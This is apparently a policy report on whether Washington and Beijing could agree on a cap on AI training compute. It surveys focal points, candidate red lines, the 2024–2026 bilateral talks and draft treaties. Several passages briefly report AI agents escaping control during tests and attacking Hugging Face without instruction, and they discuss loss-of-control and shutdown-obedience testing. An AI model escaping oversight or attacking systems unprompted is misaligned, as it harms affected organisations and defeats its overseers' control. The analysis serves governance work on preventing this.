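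The experiments' most useful result for diplomacy is that people are much less likely to settle on a simple rule when it favours one side, even if the stakes are high and both sides would gain from accepting it. The experiments show the direction of this effect, but they can't predict how likely two governments are to agree.

### Equal limits with unequal costs

The same training cap could restrict the leading state more than its rival. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that has already exceeded that limit would have to stop scaling up. A developer whose largest run was the size of Kimi K2 Thinking, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, could still train a model with 25 times as much compute. An American negotiator might see the cap as a way for the rival to catch up.

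The leader might prefer a freeze, under which no developer may exceed its own largest run so far. This rule is also simple, and it preserves the status quo, which Schelling found to be a common focal point. But it would lock in the American lead, so Beijing would probably object. Each government could therefore defend its preferred cap as the natural one. In the experiments, people in this situation fail to agree, even though both would do better with either option than with no agreement.

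Whoever frames the problem can change which answer seems natural. In another of Schelling's games, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a tax of $25 without talking. Most split it $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people split the tax equally. Talks that begin with a table of each country's largest training runs might lead to a freeze at those sizes, while starting from the principle of equal treatment would favour the same cap for every country. Schelling adds that a party that dislikes the obvious outcome can confuse the issue with extra definitions and data.

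Unlike the students, negotiators can make a bargain fairer. The laggard can compensate the leader, or the leader can offer the laggard chips or access to models. But each offer raises new questions about amounts and conditions, so the bargain loses some of the simplicity that made a single limit attractive.

### Four tests for each danger

A bright line is a limit stated so that everyone can tell whether it has been crossed. To serve as one for a training cap, a target capability should be something negotiators can state in a sentence, recognise before a developer reaches it, measure in a way that both sides accept, and convert into an amount of compute.

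| Target capability | Stated in a sentence | Recognised in advance | Measured by both sides | Converted to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons uplift | Only with a word such as "meaningful" | Partly, through trials | Possible, but slow and sensitive | Poorly |
| Offensive cyber capability | Only with a chosen level of skill | Some lines are already behind us | Yes, on shared tests | Poorly |
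| Automated AI research | Only at the extremes | Hard, because it grows gradually | Only with access to company records | Indirectly |
| Loss of control | Yes | Not reliably | Mostly after an incident | Only with a wide safety margin |
| Superintelligence | Yes | No agreed test | No | Only with a wide safety margin |

A ban on superintelligence would have the clearest wording. "No AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks" is almost as simple as "no gas". But there is no agreed test for superintelligence, whereas an observer can recognise gas. AI abilities are also uneven. One model outperformed most virologists on troubleshooting questions, yet later ones fell far short of human researchers at inventing a training method. Somebody could always point to a task at which people still do better, and a system might become dangerous long before it surpassed people at every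 task.

Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. Governments could set the limit far below any plausible estimate, but the wider the margin, the more useful AI they give up, and a government that doubts the danger will want a higher limit. The same difficulty applies to loss of control. A ban on AI that people cannot shut down is a clear rule, but current tests cannot reliably show in advance which systems would break it.

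Automated research is a continuum. At one end, a programmer accepts a model's suggestion for a line of code. Further along, models write most of the code, then propose experiments, then run them while people approve the results. At the far end, models do the research without people.

The simplest rule would be to keep AI out of AI research, but the leading laboratories began using AI this way some time ago. A ban on research without people is nearly as simple, but a company could easily evade it by employing someone to approve everything the models proposed. Governments could instead set the limit at a certain speed of progress, such as twice the previous rate. Schelling distrusted this sort of quantity, and METR could not measure it precisely even with access to Anthropic's internal data.

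Weapons uplift is a matter of degree too. Textbooks and search engines already give a would-be attacker some help, so a ban on any help would rule out ordinary biology teaching. Every practical threshold therefore relies on a vague word or an arbitrary number. Anthropic asks whether a model can "meaningfully" help someone with basic training, and Amazon required an improvement of at least a tenth of the grading scale. Both governments could run trials to measure uplift, but they would have to agree on the participants, graders and tasks, and each might fear teaching the other something about weapons.

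Cyber capability is easier to measure because testers can run the same simulated attack on any model. "No model may complete this attack" would be a precise rule. But in the joint British and American test, the two strongest models already succeeded more often than not. A new rule would need a harder test, and governments would have to choose its difficulty when no level is an obvious choice.

Even a well-chosen test has to satisfy a suspicious rival. Scher and Thiergart explain that inspectors would have to know they were testing the right model, protect both sides' secrets and have a test that works. Special hardware could help with the first two, but they consider the science of testing AI so immature that many important properties may remain impossible to verify even with that hardware.

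### Published red lines

Scientists have tried to write bright lines for AI. After a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers in the International Dialogues on AI Safety published five such lines. They said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. They also said that no system should autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious losses, or consistently mislead its makers or regulators about its ability to cross the other lines.

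It is encouraging that scientists from both countries could agree on this list, which covers most of the dangers a cap might target. But its terms "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are matters of degree. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to, yet a lawyer could argue that they had not crossed the line on cyberattacks because the losses were too small. The rule on self-improvement would also permit much of today's automated research, since people still approve it.

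The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" limits, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign announced its appeal at the United Nations on 22 September 2025 in *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The first signatories were about 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, according to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*. With less than a month left before the deadline, governments have not reached such an agreement.

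The appeal suggested several lines, including bans on designing biological weapons, on mass surveillance and on AI that impersonates people, but it left open which to draw. This probably made it easier to sign, but it also means that the signatories agreed on the need for a line without agreeing on a specific one. Surveillance and impersonation don't require a giant training run, so a compute cap would do little about either.

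An article that GCSP republished gives another list, of four fears that its author believes governments share: cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and systems that escape their operators' control. Biological weapons are the only danger on all three lists, so by Schelling's reasoning they are the natural focal point for talks. But access controls and DNA screening usually make more sense for biological weapons than a training cap does, so focusing on the danger that is easiest to agree on could lead governments away from a cap.

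### Round numbers as a substitute

If none of the dangers gives governments a usable line, they may settle on a number and leave its purpose vague. The leading candidate is 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the figure used in South Korean law, a Chinese framework and an American draft bill. The article that GCSP republished describes a proposal by the Strategic Foresight Group, a research organisation, to combine an international band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP with evidence that a model's abilities go well beyond those of earlier models. The group would review the band as algorithms improve and use it to address all four dangers on the article's list.

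Schelling imagined asking people to write down, separately, a limit on nuclear weapons, with a prize if all their answers agreed. Running the same exercise with American and Chinese officials, for a limit on AI training, could show how strong a focal point 10²⁶ is. Many might well write that number simply because they would expect the others to have seen it before.

A compute limit meets most of the criteria that the dangers fail to meet. It can be stated in one sentence, developers can calculate the size of a run before starting it, and inspectors can check it, at least in principle. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips have done and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. They expect this to be difficult in practice, partly because developers could spread a run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips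 each. They also think limits may eventually need to cover later stages of training and the running of finished models, so a treaty would have to define which computation counts.

The weakness of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold is that it is arbitrary. No study has found that models become able to help terrorists, automate research or escape control at that threshold, and smaller models keep acquiring abilities that once required larger ones. Scher and Thiergart would rather make training depend on a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe. They use compute limits as a substitute because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to judge such arguments.

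A government that asks why the limit is set at a particular number will not get a good technical answer, and it will have reason to ask again whenever the limit changes. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. Those figures lack the appeal of a round number. Negotiators could instead divide the limit by ten about every two years, but developers would get up to a tenfold efficiency gain before each cut. Every cut would also reopen the argument about which side was giving up more.

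Past use may also weaken 10²⁶ as a stopping place. Existing laws and drafts use it only to trigger closer scrutiny, and developers have probably passed it already. Schelling feared that the first use of a nuclear weapon would destroy the expectation that nobody would use one. There is no similar expectation that companies will stay below a number they routinely exceed. Governments that wanted to make 10²⁶ a cap would first have to persuade each other that it was no longer just a reporting threshold.

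## What Washington and Beijing have written and negotiated

The American and Chinese governments have both published a great deal about the dangers of AI, and since 2024 their officials have discussed some of those dangers in person. The officials have not publicly proposed a numerical limit on each other's training, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, but the subjects they chose and the ones they left out give some idea of what each side might agree to limit.

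### What 44 documents have in common

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 documents, collected in April 2024, from the U.S. and Chinese governments and AI companies. They read the documents line by line in the original languages, labelled each relevant passage with the risk or type of rule it discussed, and graded the overlap between the two countries. Strong overlap meant consistent agreement, moderate overlap meant partial agreement with notable differences, and weak overlap meant that the two sides understood a subject in fundamentally different ways or gave it very different weight.

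They found at least moderate overlap on every major risk category except privacy. The overlap on transparency was among the strongest. The American standards agency, NIST, treats information about an AI system as a basis for accountability, and a Chinese safety standard requires developers to disclose certain facts about their models. Both countries also worry about unreliable systems and want many groups to have a say in the rules.

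These subjects are easy to agree on because neither state falls behind when the other's AI becomes more reliable or easier for users to understand. The grades measure how similarly two countries write about a problem, but they can describe a danger in the same words and still both want the capability that causes it.

The sample was also uneven, with about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, though the number of quoted passages was similar. The American company documents came only from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two researchers graded each overlap independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but the team did not calculate how often its members labelled passages the same way.

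Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own public. That was sensible, since diplomats word declarations to attract signatures. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, acknowledging that misuse or loss of control could cause catastrophic harm. China did not join the governments' statement at the next summit, in Seoul.

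The biggest problem is that the American position has changed. Many of the American passages came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues expected some policies to survive the change of president, including chip export controls and a limited willingness to talk to China, and both have. They thought tone had changed most. Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety".

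### What each government has published since

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, warns that extremists could use poorly controlled AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also raises the possibility that AI could one day gather resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The framework is nonbinding guidance and sets no limit on the size of a training run.

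Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, used stronger language in a November 2026 essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

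The essay suggests that Party leaders consider the danger a legitimate subject for officials to discuss. But it doesn't commit them to anything, and a country that trails in AI has reason to publish such warnings whether or not its leaders believe them.

American documents focused more on misuse. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the national security risks that the most powerful models might pose. The plan responded to those risks mainly with government testing of models, and its title included the aim of winning a race.

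Trump's statements in 2026 have varied. In September the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. An equal cap would meet that condition, at least in principle. But two weeks later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while President Xi Jinping asked for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

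The two governments use different names for the technology. Trump's administration calls all AI "super intelligence", from chatbots and image generators to AI that could outperform people at everything. The White House said in September that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a report of the same agreement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, and its name is not evidence that either government wants to prevent superintelligence.

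### The talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments have chosen a different danger at almost every meeting.

| Meeting | Danger discussed | Result | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Misuse of AI and its risks in general | Exchange of views | Any joint commitment |
| Lima, November 2024 | AI deciding to use nuclear weapons | Statement that people must control the decision | Other weapons and all training |
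| Beijing, May 2026 | Non-state actors using powerful models | Discussion of a protocol and agreement to hold more talks | The governments' own models |
| Washington, September 2026 | Unspecified "risks and benefits", and AI incidents | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | A definition of an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI carrying out major military operations alone | An understanding that people must be involved | Details, verification and all training |

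At the talks in Geneva, the American side raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on China's technology industry. The two governments held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi were more successful in Lima, where they affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment is clear, and it was easy to accept because neither government gains by letting a machine start a nuclear war. For the same reason, neither would be tempted to break it, which may be why it didn't need inspectors. The statement does not restrict AI that advises a president, finds targets or controls conventional weapons.

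#### Beijing and the protocol on non-state actors

In May 2026, the US and Chinese governments discussed a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. They also agreed in Beijing to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The protocol would limit access to models, not their training.

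AI was a minor subject at the summit. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology competition. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, found few major new deals and no change in the underlying rivalry. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by researchers at China's Fudan University, is more positive and argues that the meeting helped make discussion of AI more pragmatic.

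Around this time, both governments treated the materials of AI as goods to trade rather than as something to limit for safety, and their concessions would, if anything, have made larger training runs easier. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, the United States eased some export controls on AI chips, including Nvidia's H200. China suspended its export controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026.

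#### Washington and the incident channel

The September agreement grew out of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials held the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism during its eighth round. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. Discussing AI within trade talks makes it easier to exchange a safety measure for lower tariffs or more chips, but an agreement on military AI or secret research would also need defence and intelligence officials.

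Xi then made a state visit to Washington. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) describes China's account of the talks, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Xi also said publicly that AI should always remain under human control. Trump had posted that morning, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said that China agreed. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts Trump's public position with the channel that Bessent was negotiating at the time.

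The White House announced late on the last day of the visit that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next exchange by November, and would open a channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the governments did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

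An incident channel could still be very useful. Suppose an American AI agent escapes during a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would have to decide whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack. Say they begin with a 30% suspicion that it was deliberate, and they expect Washington to send a prompt warning after 80% of accidents but only 20% of deliberate attacks. A warning would lower their suspicion to about 10%, while the lack of one would raise it to about 63%.

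Those numbers are hypothetical, but they show a drawback of the channel. Once it exists, a government's silence looks more suspicious, even though the government may simply not know what happened. In July, OpenAI didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, and the British testers' agents misbehaved for three days before the first alert. A government can't pass on a warning that its own companies haven't given it, so the channel would work much better if both countries required laboratories to monitor their agents and report escapes quickly.

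A state may also hesitate to report an incident that reveals a weakness or a secret project. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that officials had not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without those answers, it is hard to tell how much information either government has agreed to share.

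The Cold War offers an encouraging but limited precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, agreed in September 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents, and signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty eight months later. But the accident agreement and the treaty came out of the same arms talks, which already had limits on weapons on the agenda, and the AI dialogue has no comparable item.

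#### Shenzhen and human control of military AI

Bessent set out the American aims for the November exchange in a speech in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but warned that both countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

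Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced their understanding on military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The understanding extends the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons, but in less precise terms. Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at others to major military actions or operations. "Involved" could mean planning an operation for weeks or approving in seconds a list of targets that an AI had chosen.

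*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a week later that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Even a strict version would not limit training. Each country could build military AI as capable as it liked, as long as an officer gave the final order, and the country with the better system would still have an advantage.

As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced a separate November session of the AI dialogue or published any shared testing methods. The Shenzhen meeting may have replaced that session, or officials may have met without publicity. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

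### Whether the American lead made the talks possible

Bessent has argued that China was willing to talk about AI because the United States is ahead. This is plausible, since China may want to learn what is coming and the United States can talk without appearing weak. According to AsiaOne, Bessent also believes that American laboratories must stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks.

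One country's lead in AI can make talks possible, but it can also limit what they cover. The stronger side has good reason to discuss terrorists, accidents and weaker countries' safeguards, but little reason to discuss its own largest training runs. The agenda so far fits this pattern. If the United States sees its lead as protection, it will see an equal cap as a loss of security, even if the cap makes both countries safer from uncontrolled AI.

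The historical record suggests instead that rivals agree to limits more easily when they are roughly equal. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences once they had reached rough parity, while the American atomic monopoly made agreement harder in 1946. As the gap narrows, the United States should find it harder to draw China into talks if Bessent is right, and easier to reach an agreement if parity helps.

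The events of 2026 slightly favour the second view. China's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on some tests in July, and the two governments agreed on the dialogue and the channel in September. Berkowitz interprets the pact as an acknowledgement that the two countries are serious competitors. But American AI agents also escaped in July, and either government may have had other reasons to agree, so this one sequence of events isn't enough to distinguish between the explanations.

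The two views may also apply to different kinds of agreement. A state with a secure lead can easily offer a hotline, since it gives up almost nothing, but it can less easily accept limits on its own models. Parity probably helps more with agreements on those limits.

### What the talks should cover

American analysts disagree about which subject the dialogue should take up first. Analysts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, favour narrow technical exchange. Officials and scientists would compare ways to test models, report incidents and block dangerous users, and would leave larger political disputes to others. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported on a Brookings discussion of practical steps in October.

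Narrow exchanges let officials begin without deciding whether superintelligence is possible or who would win a race to build it. Officials lose little by trying and can stop if the other side behaves badly. Progress also doesn't depend on the personal relationship between the two presidents, which is an advantage because Trump's position has changed within weeks.

Some technical subjects are riskier to discuss than they sound, however. A detailed test for weapons uplift contains information about which steps in making a weapon are hardest, and a cyber test may reveal which attacks a government knows about. Both governments could share the general design of such tests and keep the questions secret, but then neither could check the other's results. Tests of whether a model obeys a shutdown order or hides its actions are safer to share because they reveal less about weapons, which is a practical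 reason to include loss of control early, even in a narrow technical exchange.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and the Institute for Security and Technology, which studies the security risks of new technology, would put loss of control first. The argument for this is that misuse can be addressed in other ways and in other forums, while only the countries building the most advanced AI can prevent it from escaping their control. Starting with terrorism may also use up senior officials' limited time.

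The main objection is that the two governments may not agree that loss of control is likely. Trump's "hoax" remark and the Qiushi essay express very different views, although neither shows what either country's intelligence services believe. If American negotiators proposed a plan to prevent human extinction and their president dismissed the idea the same week, Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt the offer.

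An agreement on "human control" could also be empty. The American and Chinese leaders both endorse the phrase for military AI, but it can mean that a person approves a decision, that engineers can shut a model down, or that the state controls the companies that make it. China's government already claims broad authority over its technology companies, so it could say it supports human control without changing how they train models. Negotiators would have to replace the phrase with a requirement they could check, such as having laboratories show in a drill that they can find and stop every copy of an agent.

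The Brookings approach is more likely to produce an agreement soon, but putting loss of control first is more likely to lead towards a cap. The two approaches are compatible if the technical exchange includes loss of control from the start. Bessent's plan to compare pre-release testing could include this, but it does not name the danger. Testing before release would also come too late to catch a model that escapes during development, and it would miss a powerful model that a company uses for its own research and never releases.

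### The fear that talks would restrain the leader

Sceptics of the dialogue suspect that China mainly wants to slow the United States down. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, supported the September agreement but said that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

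China's requests give this suspicion some support. Roytburg reports that looser American controls on AI chips were among Xi's main aims for the September visit. A country that asks for more chips while urging caution would gain from a rule that slowed only the leader. But China could still be sincere, because a state in a prisoner's dilemma can prefer a cap on both sides and still want as many chips as possible until there is one.

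China also objects to being excluded. When a reporter asked on 16 November about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and criticised closed and exclusive groups, according to Yicai's *各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). Beijing would probably see a limit written by American allies, or one that froze each country at its present level, as another attempt to hold China back. It might respond differently to an equal limit it had helped to write.

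In Chow's article, former American officials argue that safety talks would also serve American interests by giving Washington insight into China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good answer to American sceptics, but it also gives sceptics in China a reason to stay away. If each side treats the meetings as a way to gather intelligence, both will send officials who know little and disclose little. Inspections of data centres would raise more serious suspicions of spying.

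An offer to give something up would reveal more about either side's motives than a speech. China could offer to let foreign evaluators test an unreleased model, or accept a limit below its own largest training run. The United States could offer the same, or offer China more chips in return for inspections of how Chinese companies use them. Neither has publicly made such an offer, so outsiders cannot tell whether either government sincerely wants restraint or only wants to restrain the other.

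### What the absence of a cap reveals

None of these agreements limits training, but both governments might still want a cap. They might have failed to agree on one because they distrust each other, lack a way to verify compliance, or are waiting for clearer evidence of danger. They also had very little time to negotiate, because almost two years passed between the Lima statement and the first AI dialogue under Trump.

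The lack of an agreed cap is only weak evidence that Washington and Beijing don't both want one. As a rough illustration, suppose an observer in 2024 saw a 30% chance that both governments would prefer an enforceable cap to a race, and only a 10% chance that, if they did, they would agree on one by the end of 2026. If there is no agreement by then, the observer's estimate should fall from 30% to about 28%.

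Trump's public rejections of global rules are stronger evidence that the two governments do not both want a cap. If there was a 30% chance that an American president would make such statements when both governments privately wanted a cap, perhaps as a bargaining tactic, and a 90% chance when they did not, hearing them should lower the same observer's estimate that both want one from 30% to about 13%. The exact figures are guesses, but it is reasonable to learn more from what a leader says about limits than from the failure to sign one.

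Actions that cost money are even more revealing. The United States already limits China's access to computing power, at some cost to its own chipmakers. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips for China, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the leaders left unresolved.

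These controls make large training runs slower and more expensive for Chinese developers, but unlike a cap, they set no maximum size, and they don't restrict American developers at all. Bessent says the H200 is still the best chip China can buy under licence. It matches the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so a large enough cluster could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

Washington has therefore shown that it will accept losses to keep computing power from a rival, as Emery-Xu and colleagues expect of a confident leader. China's response suggests that it, too, considers the capability valuable. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips. A government that expected to accept a low cap soon would have less reason to spend money on that effort, although it might still want domestic chips in case the talks failed.

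The agreements show where the two governments think they can cooperate without giving up much. Neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war, a terrorist to obtain a weapon or an accident to look like an attack. A government can keep a promise on any of these subjects and still build more powerful AI. None of the published agreements mentions automated research, where a promise would have to restrict the laboratories.

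## What draft agreements prohibit and what they exempt for armed forces

Researchers outside government have drafted agreements that would restrict AI laboratories. The danger each drafter names largely determines how low the limit on training is, how long it lasts and whether it applies to armed forces.

### A ban aimed at superintelligence

MIRI's 2025 draft agreement is the most detailed. Scher and colleagues wrote it to prevent human extinction, and its preamble mentions "the deaths of all people". Each party would promise not to develop superintelligence or allow work that materially advances towards it. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

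No inspector could safely test for that ability, so under the draft the signatories would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would need to measure only the size of a training run, and would not have to prove what the developer intended.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit code and data, use only approved methods, and need written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
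| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

A technical body could allow exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars. People could also keep using the 50 to 100 models that already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025.

Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because it was slightly below the compute used to train strong models of the time, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They wanted to leave a margin for better training methods, but if those methods become three times as efficient each year, as they assume, the margin lasted only a year.

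The research limits are meant to stop this erosion. They cover research on methods that make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways to spread a training run across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical.

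That argument is weaker now than in 2025 because it covers only human researchers. The draft is based on the assumption that existing models cannot contribute much to AI research, but METR has since found that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Inspectors would also have to check what existing models are being used for, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting a large training run.

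The United States and China would form the executive council, and each could veto any decision. The council could later admit other members. According to MIRI's *Summary*, enforcement would start with sanctions and, as a last resort, could include targeted cyber or military attacks on a project to build superintelligence. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but the others could use that year to make sure it could not build superintelligence afterwards.

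Scher and colleagues argue that states unworried by misaligned AI might still join the agreement, because a halt would also reduce misuse, mass unemployment and instability between great powers. This is plausible for a state that fears its rival's dominance, since the draft would stop the rival too, but much less so for a state that fears only terrorists. That state would have to accept foreign inspectors, research bans and possibly decades of restrictions, all of which follow from the belief that a single superintelligence anywhere would be fatal. It could get most of the protection it wants from access controls and DNA screening.

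### Three other designs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier treaty text now mainly of historical interest, proposed a moratorium above the same threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and regulation from 10²¹. Its preamble names both uncontrolled AI and human misuse.

Unlike MIRI's text, Miotti's also banned possessing and using models trained with more compute than the limit. GPT-4 had taken about 20 times the limit, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw it. But the text left inspections to later negotiations. A future international agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely.

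The philosopher William MacAskill proposed a much smaller commitment in a 2026 note published by Forethought, a research organisation. His main concern is the speed of change, and he treats AI takeover as one danger among many. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI greatly accelerates technological progress, could bring new weapons, automated armies and a scramble for resources in space within a few years.

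The note sets no limit in FLOP. A panel of experts, guided by benchmarks, would declare that an intelligence explosion had begun. The United States would then pause frontier AI development for a month and hold a convention to draft treaties. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too, though the United States would probably make the final decisions. MacAskill thinks the United States would agree because it could keep its lead while making theft, supply cut-offs and pre-emptive attacks less likely.

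Pausing alone for a month would use up 11% to 17% of a lead of six to nine months. That is a small sacrifice compared with a cap lasting decades, but a month is very little time for rivals to negotiate treaties. The trigger would also be hard to apply, as METR's uncertain estimates for Anthropic suggest. A reader of the note warned that the panel might declare an explosion too early, and that some governments might promise large concessions because they expected never to make them.

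The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, recommends the scenario it describes in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, countries declare their computing power, pause all new training, negotiate, and then resume training under rules that make frontier companies publish their algorithms.

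Plan A limits AI capability instead of compute. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the scenario, both countries would raise a shared capability ceiling at the same time. They would hold it for about a decade at the level of the most brilliant humans, while AI systems in closely guarded data centres worked on alignment. Automated research would therefore continue, but both governments would supervise it.

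A moving ceiling requires somebody to decide what is too dangerous, and Plan A has no formal procedure for this. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until China gives way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that governments sign agreements largely to avoid settling disputes this way. One Plan A author replied that even this arrangement would improve on the present, and invited better ideas. The objection is strong because governments can't settle a dispute about capability by counting, as they can with FLOP.

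| Draft | Danger named | Limit | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Uncontrolled AI and misuse | 10²⁴ FLOP, including use and possession | Explicitly covered |
| Scher and colleagues | Extinction caused by superintelligence | 10²⁴ FLOP, plus research limits | Covered, with lighter monitoring of sensitive sites |
| MacAskill, for Forethought | Change too fast to govern | One-month pause | No exemption |
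| AI Futures Project | Uncontrolled superintelligence or one country's dominance | Shared ceiling on capability | Covered, because all chips are |

### Deciding when a cap can rise

Finke examined earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found none that stated what would count as success. They mostly set out how an unhappy member can leave. An AI cap needs more than exit terms, because its members forgo some of the benefits of AI every year it stays in force.

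Members who signed for different reasons will disagree about when to raise the limit. Suppose one fears misuse, another fears economic upheaval and a third fears loss of control, and the chances of solving these problems within five years are 80%, 50% and 20%. If the problems are independent, the limit has a 92% chance of rising in that time if solving any one of them is enough, but only an 8% chance if members must solve all three.

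The two proposals handle deadlock differently, which would matter a great deal to a government unsure of its rival's motives. Under the MIRI draft, a lasting change to the limit needs the consent of both council members, so the more worried one can keep the cap where it is. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years, but only by agreement, so the least worried member could let it lapse.

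None of the simpler conditions for ending the cap works well. If it ends on a fixed date, developers can prepare to race as soon as it expires. If it ends after a period without AI accidents, someone who wants to keep the cap can stage an accident, and a safe record under the cap is little evidence that the larger models that follow would be safe. An expert council could judge whether safety research had succeeded, but Finke expects governments to resist handing over that decision.

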